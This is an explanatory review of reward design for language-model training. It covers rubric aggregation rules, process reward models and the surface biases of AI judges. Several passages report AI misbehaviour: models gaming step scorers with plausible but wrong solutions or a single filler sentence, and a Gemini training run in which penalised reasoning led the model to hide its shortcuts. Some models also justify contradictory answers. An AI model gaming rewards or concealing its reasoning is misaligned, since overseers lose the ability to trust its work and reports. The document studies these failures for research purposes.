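Changing the aggregation rule by grouping the criteria, without rewording them, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. ProRubric recovered 10.8, but giving one overall mark for the whole rubric worked just as well, and so did giving partial credit for incomplete groups. All-or-nothing scoring therefore doesn't seem essential. None of these methods scores each criterion alone and then adds up the results. The failure clauses contributed 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

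### What grouping leaves unsolved

ProRubric's appropriateness score of 36.8 is far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to compensation between groups, since adding material can still complete another group. One of their rubrics, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, shows how much compensation is still possible. Its 32 criteria form four groups.

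| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognizing an emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Expected examinations and scans | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

An answer that fails to send the user to hospital but completes the other three groups scores 174 of 233 points, or 75%. The first group can also be too strict. An answer that sends the user straight to hospital but leaves out advice not to eat or drink triggers the group's failure clause and gets none of its 59 points.

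However, compensation between groups can't explain the whole gap, because the single-group version has no other group to compensate with and its appropriateness was no better. Something else must also reduce appropriateness, such as an incomplete rubric, the problem Mahmoud and colleagues identified.

Another experiment supports that explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of ProRubric because it is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria. That overlap makes the improvement less surprising, but the improvement still suggests that the rubrics were missing something important. Adding the criterion helped the weighted sum about as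 much as grouping did, and the two changes together helped more than either did alone.

### Subjects where answers didn't get worse

The researchers also trained models on science, dialogue and creative writing. They measured appropriateness in all four subjects with the same four general criteria, including whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. Two judges also compared answers without a rubric. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

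| Subject | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Writing improved clearly under both rules. In dialogue, appropriateness fell under the weighted sum, mostly because answers included more unnecessary material. Even so, both judges preferred the trained model more often.

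Whether the trained model's science answers improved depends on how much one values focus. They were more complete but contained more unnecessary material, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated them better overall while GPT-5.6-luna did not. Grouping the original criteria also helped less in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Many science criteria require a derivation rather than a mention, and the researchers suspect that judges struggle with a long list of such requirements, which would make rewriting the groups more important.

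Part of the difference between subjects may come from what their rubrics reward. In medicine, naming an item without analysing it earned about a third as much credit as adding real but unrequested substance. In science and writing, it earned no detectable credit. But the writing rubrics also gave substantial credit for unrequested substance, and the trained writing model still improved, so the edit test doesn't fully predict where training will do harm. The researchers don't explain this discrepancy.

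Tests with fixed answers showed no comparable collapse. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, the smaller model fell from 65.2% to 62.6% with the weighted sum and was nearly unchanged at 65.1% with ProRubric. The larger model barely changed under either rule. On GPQA-Diamond, the smaller model trained on science rose from 41.1% to 44.7% with the weighted sum and to 43.9% with ProRubric. The larger one gained about seven points with either rule. Differences between the two rules on GPQA-Diamond varied too much from run to run to favour either.

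Multiple-choice questions give a model no credit for extra material, so they can't detect padding. The medical results suggest that training did little damage to what the model knew and mostly harmed how it decided what to tell the user. A developer who checked only MedQA could easily have missed this.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

A criterion's weight also doesn't fully determine how much it affects the score. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and its average score for answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by this gain:

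effective weight = stated weight × (average score when met − average score when not met)

Suppose the judge gives credit for the ambulance advice 70% of the time when it is present and 30% of the time when it is absent, perhaps because it misclassifies vague advice to "seek help". The gain is the difference between these rates, 0.4, so the stated weight of 10 becomes an effective weight of 4. If a minor point is easy to check and has a gain of 0.9, its weight of 5 becomes 4.5. The minor point then has more influence than the decision, although the rubric gives it half the weight.

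Fan and colleagues mostly studied judges that give a continuous score, based on how much more probability they assign to "yes" than to "no". With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains varied widely between criteria. The judge's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when this unevenness favoured the answer that met more criteria, and 86.4% when it favoured the other answer.

Equalizing all the gains made the rankings worse. Even when the researchers used the true labels to do it, the share of answer sets in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies its random errors. If scores for met and unmet answers differ by 2 points on average but vary randomly by 4, rescaling the difference to 20 increases the random variation to 40.

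The researchers got better results from a gentler solution, which limited extreme scores to a range calculated from each set of answers so that no single criterion could dominate. This raised the share of correctly ordered sets to 77.2%. Training Mistral-7B on the limited scores raised its result on WritingBench, a test of writing, from 43.3 to 52.2, while training on the raw scores raised it to 45.8.

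Limiting extreme scores helps a score reflect how many criteria an answer meets, but it doesn't address compensation because it doesn't make any one criterion essential. Fan and colleagues treat the answer that meets more criteria as the better one, and by that standard answer B, which meets nine, should score higher than answer A, which meets five.

### Strict rules and unreliable judges

Some developers make certain criteria essential. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models on questions about images and give an answer a total score of zero if it fails any essential criterion. Under that rule, answer A would keep its 30 points and answer B would get none. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed serious error cancels the credit for everything else. In *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on AI agent safety, breaking a non-negotiable rule gives a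 penalty score for that whole part of the rubric. Yu and colleagues made several changes at once, so the improvements they report don't show how much the strict rule contributed.

Rules that require every criterion in a group to be met depend on reliable judges. If a judge recognizes a met criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass a response that meets all the criteria 77% of the time for a group of five and only 60% of the time for a group of ten.

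Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found that strictness can do more harm than compensation. They studied criteria that make sense only if another criterion is met. Credit for using evidence well, for example, should depend on the facts being right. They compared a plain weighted sum, a strict rule that removes the credit when the prerequisite fails, and a softer rule that reduces it:

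adjusted credit = original credit × (p + (1 − p) × r)

Here p is the estimated probability that the answer meets the prerequisite, and r is the share of credit to keep if it doesn't, set at 0.2 for strong prerequisites and 0.6 for weak ones. Suppose a criterion has a credit of 0.9 and a strong prerequisite with p = 0.3. The weighted sum keeps the full 0.9, the strict rule gives 0, and the softer rule gives 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40.

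Averaged across medical, writing and legal benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0 when trained under the strict rule, 66.4 under the weighted sum and 72.6 under the softer rule. These benchmarks use rubrics too, so higher scores don't prove that the answers were better. But people also compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them. When they had a preference, they chose the softer rule's answer over the weighted sum's 73% of the time.

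This seems to conflict with the success of ProRubric, which is also strict. ProRubric may still succeed because its judge gives one verdict on a whole group instead of multiplying separate verdicts, so a single misjudged detail need not cancel the group. ProRubric's partial-credit version did as well as the strict one, which fits the finding that strictness isn't necessary.

### When a weighted sum is the right rule

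A weighted sum makes sense when each point is valuable on its own. A literature review that covers eight of ten important methods is nearly as useful as one that covers all ten, but an all-or-nothing rule would give it no credit. On ResearchQA, a test of research questions where breadth matters, ProRubric scored 61.1 with the smaller model, slightly below the weighted sum's 62.9.

Partial credit also gives a model something to learn from. If all of its answers to a question receive the same score, the model learns nothing about which is better. This happened for about two thirds of the sets of answers in the single-group version of ProRubric. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues mathematically for separate verdicts. It estimates that a single comparison based on ten equally weighted criteria gives about a hundredth as much information about any one of them as a comparison on that criterion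 alone. In practice, combining the criteria probably loses less than this suggests, because training on one overall mark worked as well as ProRubric.

Deleting the minor criteria isn't a good idea either. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on only the essential criteria, it scored 34.9% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for a model trained on the full rubric. The gap may exaggerate the loss because HealthBench also rewards minor points, but useful details have some value once an answer has made the right decision.

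The choice of rule may matter much less for ranking answers that already exist. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how they combined them. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, a simple weighted sum picked the preferred answer in 73.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for a version that added up the criteria in a hierarchy. They didn't test all-or-nothing groups, so the result shows only that rearranging a weighted sum makes little difference. It is also weak evidence about training, where a model can learn to write answers like B.

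## Do models that score each reasoning step recognise valid reasoning?

A process reward model, or step scorer, reads a problem and a partial solution and gives the latest step a score between 0 and 1. Rubric grading requires someone to write a rubric for each problem, and the judge often needs a reference answer too. A trained step scorer needs neither. If its scores tracked validity, graders could use them to find solutions that reach the right answer through unsound steps, even on problems nobody has solved.

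### How a step scorer learns

Developers train a step scorer on solutions with labelled steps. In the oldest method, people read every step and mark it right or wrong. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes these labels as accurate but too expensive to collect in large numbers.

A cheaper method needs only the final answer. A model continues the solution several times from the end of a given step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that succeed, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes:

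step label = continuations that reach the reference answer / all continuations

If six of eight continuations from step 3 reach the correct answer, step 3 gets a label of 0.75. Labelling a ten-step solution this way takes 80 continuations, and no person has to read the solution.

A human label records whether a step is valid, while an estimated label records whether it is likely to lead to a correct answer. A capable model may correct a wrong step later, which gives the wrong step a high label. A weak model may fail on a hard problem wherever it starts, which gives valid steps labels near zero. On a yes-or-no question, about half the continuations from a nonsensical step will reach the right answer by luck. Estimated labels therefore share some of the weakness of outcome grading. Zheng and colleagues list several attempts to improve them, such as checking steps with formal verification software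 or having people label only the steps where automatic labels are uncertain.

With either kind of label, a common way to train the scorer is to penalise each score according to how far it is from the label:

penalty = −label × ln(score) − (1 − label) × ln(1 − score)

For a correct step, with a label of 1, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30.

The mix of labels also affects what the scorer learns. If a solution first goes wrong in step 8 and the labels stop there, a scorer that called every step correct would be right about seven of the eight. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) partly blames this imbalance for what it calls overcredit bias, a tendency to give too much credit to steps that are fluent and plausible on their own.

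### From four scores to one

To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores. Suppose that Mia buys four pens at $3 each, pays with a $20 note and gives half of her change to her brother. How much does she keep? One solution has four steps:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = $12.
2. The change is 20 − 12 = $6.
3. Half of $6 is $3.
4. Mia keeps $3.

Only step 2 contains a mistake, because the later steps follow correctly from it. A scorer that judges each step separately might give the four steps 0.96, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.86. It might give 0.80, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.80 to a second solution that is correct but clumsily written.

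| Rule | Solution with the mistake | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.39 |

The last-step rule picks the wrong solution here. The mean picks the right one only narrowly, because good steps offset the bad one, just as minor criteria can in a weighted sum. Under the minimum or the product, one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. The product also penalises longer solutions, since four steps scored 0.95 multiply to 0.81 and ten to 0.60.

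The last-step rule makes more sense for a scorer that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. The mistake in step 2 should then lower all the later scores too, so the last score reflects the whole solution. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, choose the rule to suit the scorer. They use the last score from Skywork's open scorers, which estimate the chance of success, and the minimum from Qwen's scorer, which looks for the first error.

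A solution can also consist entirely of valid steps and make no progress. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) ranked nine models on mathematics problems, once with a step scorer and once with a rubric-based score for whole solutions. The two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.15). Phi-4-Reasoning came first under the step scorer and eighth under the rubric, because it kept repeating itself and each repeated step was valid. Nine models are too few to measure the correlation precisely, and the rubric could have its own faults, but the example shows that scoring steps one at a time can miss a lack of progress.

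One recent design lowers the scores that the scorer is unsure about. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a scorer to produce a second number, c, which is larger when the score is more reliable, and then adjusts the score:

adjusted score = score − 0.5 × √(score × (1 − score) / (c + 1))

A score of 0.80 falls to 0.70 if c is 3, but only to 0.75 if c is 15. This adjustment helps with doubtful scores but can do little about a step that the scorer wrongly rates as valid with high confidence.

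### Early evidence for scoring steps

Two studies of mathematics problems made the original case for step labels. One, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school word problems. Both kinds led to about the same share of correct answers, and final-answer feedback needed far fewer labels. But getting sound steps required either step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. With the study's best method, 3.4% of the solutions with correct answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

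In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 human step labels. They had a model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem, then compared methods of picking one. A scorer trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. The two scorers had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller comparison with matched data.

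These results are good evidence that step scores help choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues didn't use those scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their study didn't test what happens when a model can adapt to the scorer.

Zheng and colleagues describe later step scorers that guide a search before the solution is complete, others that write a critique before giving a score, and versions for program code, translation and web browsing. Developers also use step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these rewards give more detailed feedback than a reward for the final answer, but are harder to collect and easier to hack if they are badly specified.

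### Scoring a solution without its question

A scorer should need the question to check whether a solution is valid. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by removing or changing parts of the scorer's input. Removing the question changed the scores less than removing half of the solution did, and usually left the ranking of solutions much the same.

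They also measured the effect on choosing answers. A Qwen mathematics model wrote 16 solutions to each problem in four benchmarks, and Skywork's smaller scorer picked the solution whose last step scored highest.

| What the scorer saw | Average accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|
| Question and solution | 66.5% |
| Solution only | 66.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% |
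| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% |
| No scorer, one solution per problem | 64.4% |

When the scorer chose from 16 solutions, it raised accuracy by 2.1 points. Removing the question reduced that gain by 0.4 points, or about a fifth. When the scorer chose from four solutions, removing the question halved the gain. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance, and on two of the four benchmarks, accuracy with 16 solutions was slightly higher without the question.

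A second experiment used a weaker model, which left more room for improvement, and a scorer based on Llama. Using the scorer to pick the best of eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8% to 33.0%. When the scorer was not given the question, accuracy was 31.1%, so it again kept more than three quarters of its benefit. When the researchers attached another problem's question to each solution, accuracy fell to 23.2%, lower than without the scorer.

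Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly assess whether a solution is consistent, and not whether it follows from the question. The experiments support the first half better than the second. A solution often reveals its question, so anyone who reads "four pens cost 4 × 3 = $12" and "the change is 20 − 12" can reconstruct most of Mia's problem, and a good teacher could mark the arithmetic without having seen it. The scorers also use the question when they have it. Changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than removing the question did, as one would expect from a scorer that compares the question with the solution.

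Misread questions would be a harder test. Someone who overlooks that Mia gives away half of her change will do the arithmetic correctly and answer $8, and a scorer can only detect the mistake by checking the solution against the question. Since removing the question did so little harm, either such misreadings were rare among the solutions, or the scorers were already missing many of them even when they had the question. Xu and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities. The second would be more serious, because scorers would then give high marks to careful work on the wrong problem.

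### Harmless rewording and broken logic

Tiwari and colleagues tested more kinds of change, using GPT-4o to edit existing solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four of these edits should not affect the score, and four should lower it. They measured the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two scorers with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Edit | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
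|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Attach another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The harmless edits barely changed either scorer's scores. This is encouraging because judges of whole answers often favour longer or better-formatted ones. The harmful edits had much less consistent effects. False assumptions lowered the Qwen scorer's scores sharply on average, but many solutions that contained one still scored highly. Most of the harmful edits had little effect on the Skywork scorer's scores. The paper is inconsistent about mismatched questions. Its text describes Skywork as reliably penalising them and Qwen as largely missing them, but its averages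 show a larger drop for Qwen.

Some of the weak reactions may be reasonable. The paper's example of a false assumption adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step and leaves the calculation unchanged. The step is now unjustified, so a scorer that detects errors should lower its score. But Skywork's scorer estimates whether the solution will reach the right answer, and it may still do so. Removing the question doesn't introduce an error into the reasoning, so there is little reason for the score to fall if the scorer can infer the question from the solution.

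For the Qwen scorer, these averages don't fit well with Tiwari and colleagues' claim that step scorers detect fluent writing instead of verifying reasoning. Changing the numbers in the questions left the solutions just as fluent but lowered the average score by 0.85. The edits are better evidence that scorers detect only some errors, and that different scorers miss different ones. The researchers also found that, for some scorers but not others, artificial text designed with access to the scorer's internal workings could greatly raise the scores of flawed solutions.

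### Training on step scores alone

A training experiment by Tiwari and colleagues gives stronger grounds for concern. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on problems from AIME 2024. The only reward was the step scorer's score, so a wrong final answer reduced the reward only if it lowered that score. They ran the experiment once with Skywork's smaller scorer and once with Qwen's.

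In the paper's summary, the model reaches rewards above 0.9 while its accuracy stays below 4%. That summary covers two runs with quite different results. With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The model trained with the Skywork scorer wrote elaborate solutions that looked like serious mathematics but were wrong. To measure how much of the higher reward came from wording, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems from AIME 2025 without changing the mathematics.

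| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.246 |
| Trained model, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Trained model, as written | 0.641 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that:

share due to style = (0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

The other 57% remained after rewording, but it isn't good evidence of better reasoning, because the model still solved almost none of the training problems. It could have come from features that rephrasing doesn't change, such as more steps or more advanced methods, whether or not the steps were right.

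Rephrasing had almost no effect on ordinary solutions, so the drop of 0.169 suggests that training produced particular wordings that the scorer responds to. The comparison isn't exact, because the test on ordinary solutions used Skywork's larger scorer. Still, a developer who had run only that test might have concluded that style didn't matter.

With the Qwen scorer, the model stopped doing mathematics and answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a scorer that checks for errors gives it full marks. Under the minimum rule, adding another step can never raise the solution's score and may lower it.

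The two failures resemble those of one-sided rubrics. Scoring an answer mostly on what it includes can reward padding, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with presence criteria, while only subtracting for mistakes can give the highest score to an answer that says almost nothing. Skywork's scorer did require the model to appear to make progress, which may be why the model kept writing. Checking the final answer as well would have caught both failures immediately, and Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining that check with step scoring.

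The experiment was close to a worst case. The model was very small and could solve almost none of the problems, so it had few successes to build on, and changing its style was much easier than learning competition mathematics. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% to 4% is about one solved problem. A stronger model might well have improved its reasoning along with its reward on problems within its reach. Mang and colleagues did get more sound solutions by training a model on scores for its reasoning, but their scorer had a separate rubric for each problem. The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues therefore shows that two respectable scorers can fail badly as the only reward, but not how often this happens in better conditions.

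### Process rewards in deductive reasoning

Process rewards can also fail to teach the model anything. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small Qwen models on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of statements such as "2 crab cakes cost $12 more than 2 burritos", and in the other it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules. The researchers removed or altered a necessary link in half of the puzzles so that they had no valid solution, which the model was supposed to recognise.

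The researchers report trying many process rewards, none of which worked for any of the three models on either kind of puzzle. They divided the reasoning by sentence, line, or explicit step markers. They rewarded the reasoning separately from the answer, and also combined the two rewards. The scores came from a language model judge, rules that checked the values of intermediate variables, and measures of the model's own uncertainty. Even the rewards that looked sensible suited only one kind of puzzle.

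This evidence is useful because researchers often don't publish failed attempts, but it has limits. The report is a short appendix without figures, so readers can't tell how close any design came to working. None of the designs was a process reward model trained on labelled steps. Grading only the final answer also failed on the price puzzles, where all three models ended up answering "Unknown" every time. That answer was correct only for the unsolvable puzzles, so their accuracy was 50%.

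The puzzles may have been too hard for these models to learn by trial and error, since a model learns nothing from a set of attempts that all fail. When the researchers added a correct worked solution to each set, the best model's accuracy on the price puzzles rose from 50% to 99.3%. This method works only when the correct derivation is already available. Here a program could supply it because the researchers had generated the puzzles from a known chain of steps.

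### What happens when training penalises written reasoning

Even a perfect step scorer could grade only what a model writes, which may not be how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports a test that asks a model, in separate conversations, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both questions, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. Both answers can't be right, so at least some of these arguments probably justified an answer that the model already favoured. The rate was as high as 13% for one production model, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. All of these models are old, and the low rates for the two reasoning models suggest that the problem may be less common in newer models.

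Conmy also found models using subtly illogical steps to make a guess at a hard mathematics problem look like a proof. A good scorer could in principle catch those steps, but it would have much more trouble with the contradictory comparisons, because each argument can look reasonable on its own and the contradiction appears only when someone reads the two answers together.

Scoring the written reasoning can make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

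Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related words appeared in the reasoning. Meanwhile, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by 26%, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Anyone counting hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

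In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the change. However, the evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards instead of designing it as an experiment. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different elsewhere.

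Rewarding valid steps could have a similar effect to penalising shortcuts. A step marked as a guess would probably score lower than the same guess presented as a deduction, so training could teach the model to hide its guesses. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who follow this policy can still score the steps of the solution shown to the user. Leaving the reasoning unscored gives them a more candid record of how the model worked, but they can't correct bad reasoning directly.

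## Which surface features do judges mistake for good reasoning?

Rewording a solution barely changed the scores that step scorers gave it. Judges and reward models that score a whole answer respond more to features that have little to do with whether the reasoning is sound. Researchers usually measure this by rewriting an answer so that one feature changes and the content stays the same. Rewriting can also introduce other changes, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model add the feature to each answer and then remove it again, and compared the two rewritten versions.

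Judges also change some verdicts when they see exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract these changes:

effect of the feature = share of verdicts that change after the rewrite − share that change on a repeat of the original prompt

If 19% of verdicts change after the rewrite and 4% change on a repeat, the effect is 15 percentage points.

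A judge's preference for a surface feature isn't always a bias, since features such as headings may make an answer easier to use. One way to tell is to check whether people share the preference, though their votes are better evidence of what readers find useful than of what is true.

### Length

Length is one of the oldest concerns. Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that length correlated with people's choices in the kind of data used to train reward models. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' newer test, models preferred the longer version of an answer 60.1% of the time. But the longer versions sometimes added information. In the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise includes jogging, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, and some readers would value those details.

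In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the effects of length and completeness separately. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer and the same text cut to about 40% of its length. A third set compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the code that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

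| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

All five judges chose the complete answer over the cut one in at least 88% of pairs. Length was a fair sign of quality there, but Llama and the two Gemini models also preferred padded answers, which is a bias. Claude's apparent preference for short answers is a difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. These models are old, and newer judges may behave differently.

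Vagueness may be a bigger problem for rubrics than length. When Bharadwaj and colleagues replaced a few specific claims with many broad ones, reward models disagreed with most human readers on more than half of the pairs. A judge with this weakness could easily give credit for mentioning the right topic when the criterion requires a particular claim.

### Headings and lists

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown. On 30 of the pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. That suggests the judges are biased toward formatting, though two readers are a weak basis for comparison.

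Bharadwaj and colleagues found much closer agreement between models and people. Their models preferred answers written as lists 89.5% of the time, but reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. The test questions were single sentences from real chats, and many such questions suit a list. People also favored lists in the reward models' training data, choosing the answer with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it.

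The researchers then retrained the reward models on examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. This reduced the models' disagreement with people about vague answers by 22.8 points, but raised their disagreement about lists from 12.6% to 17.3%. Penalising a feature that readers like can therefore make a judge worse.

Formatting also tends to make answers longer, which can make its effect hard to separate from that of length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits this problem by using pairs in which the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one, but length could still influence the result.

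### Confident tone

To isolate the effect of confidence, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite a wrong answer as an expert's statement of certainty. The rewrite uses words such as "unquestionably" but keeps the false claim and adds no sources. If a judge accepts the rewritten answer more often, the confident tone is the likely cause. A judge with this bias would also penalise calibrated answers, because an answer that expresses 60% confidence sounds weaker than one that expresses certainty.

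False authority can have a large effect on judges. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave five judges multiple-choice questions and added statements that attributed a wrong answer to an authority. Average accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points, depending on the subject. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 3 points in mathematics, where its original accuracy was 94%, but 17 in history, where it was 69%. A judge that can work out the answer probably relies less on such cues. Confident wording alone may have less effect than false authority, which looks like evidence.

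Lukassen and colleagues tested how emotional tone affects typed decision models. These models give a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and are much cheaper to run than ordinary language model judges. They compared two correct solutions, one clearer than the other. When the researchers rewrote the clearer solution in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Part of that drop may be reasonable, because an angry explanation of a mathematics problem can be harder to follow. Language model judges from 2026 were less biased overall.

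### Agreement with the user

Some questions reveal the answer the user hopes for, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions like this and rewrote the answers to agree more with the user. Three language model judges chose the more agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

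Reward models chose the agreeable version about as often as people did but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Two readers who each choose at random will both pick the agreeable version about half the time, yet disagree on about half the pairs, so similar averages don't show that a judge shares people's reasons.

Agreement with the user is a fair sign of quality when the user is right. The experiment suggests that judges favor flattery more than people do. It is weaker evidence that flattery makes judges accept false claims, because many of the questions were matters of opinion.

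### Phrases that announce care

*UNMASK* (2026), which looks for misleading shortcuts in labelled text, examined preference data for mathematics problems. It found that answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had 22.7 times the odds of being preferred. This is a correlation, and one strong model that habitually uses the phrase could explain it. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to reward the phrase itself.

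Wang and colleagues inserted a similar phrase, "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it", between two answers, and judges from the DeepSeek family became more likely to choose the second. The researchers suspect that these judges treat later text as the conclusion of earlier reasoning. Because the phrase was not part of either answer, the experiment doesn't show that a model can raise its own score by writing it.

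When a model says it is checking its answer, the check often changes little. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the re-checks confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This extra text made up 17% to 48% of the reasoning and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

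A good check should confirm a right answer, so the 90% isn't a failure rate. The gain in accuracy isn't trivial either. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of two points removes a tenth of its errors. But the words "let me check" are weak evidence that a check will find a mistake. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), checking after the answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five fixes were to formatting.

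A judge applying a criterion such as "checks its work" may give credit to a solution that only announces a check. Suppose Mia pays for $12 of pens with $20, and a solution that wrongly gives her $6 in change ends with "Let me check this: half of $6 is $3, so the answer is correct." That sentence repeats the last calculation and misses the error. A real check would add the $12 for the pens to the $6 in change and notice that they don't make $20. A judge can recognise the announcement from its wording, but it has to follow the calculation to see that the check is empty. If it gives credit for the announcement, training will reward the phrase, which is easier to learn than checking.

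### Features of reasoning that predict accuracy

*EDGE-GRPO* (2025) reports that, for most of the models it tested, answers containing phrases such as "check again" were less accurate than the model's average. Hard problems lead to both more checking and more mistakes, so this doesn't mean that checking does harm.

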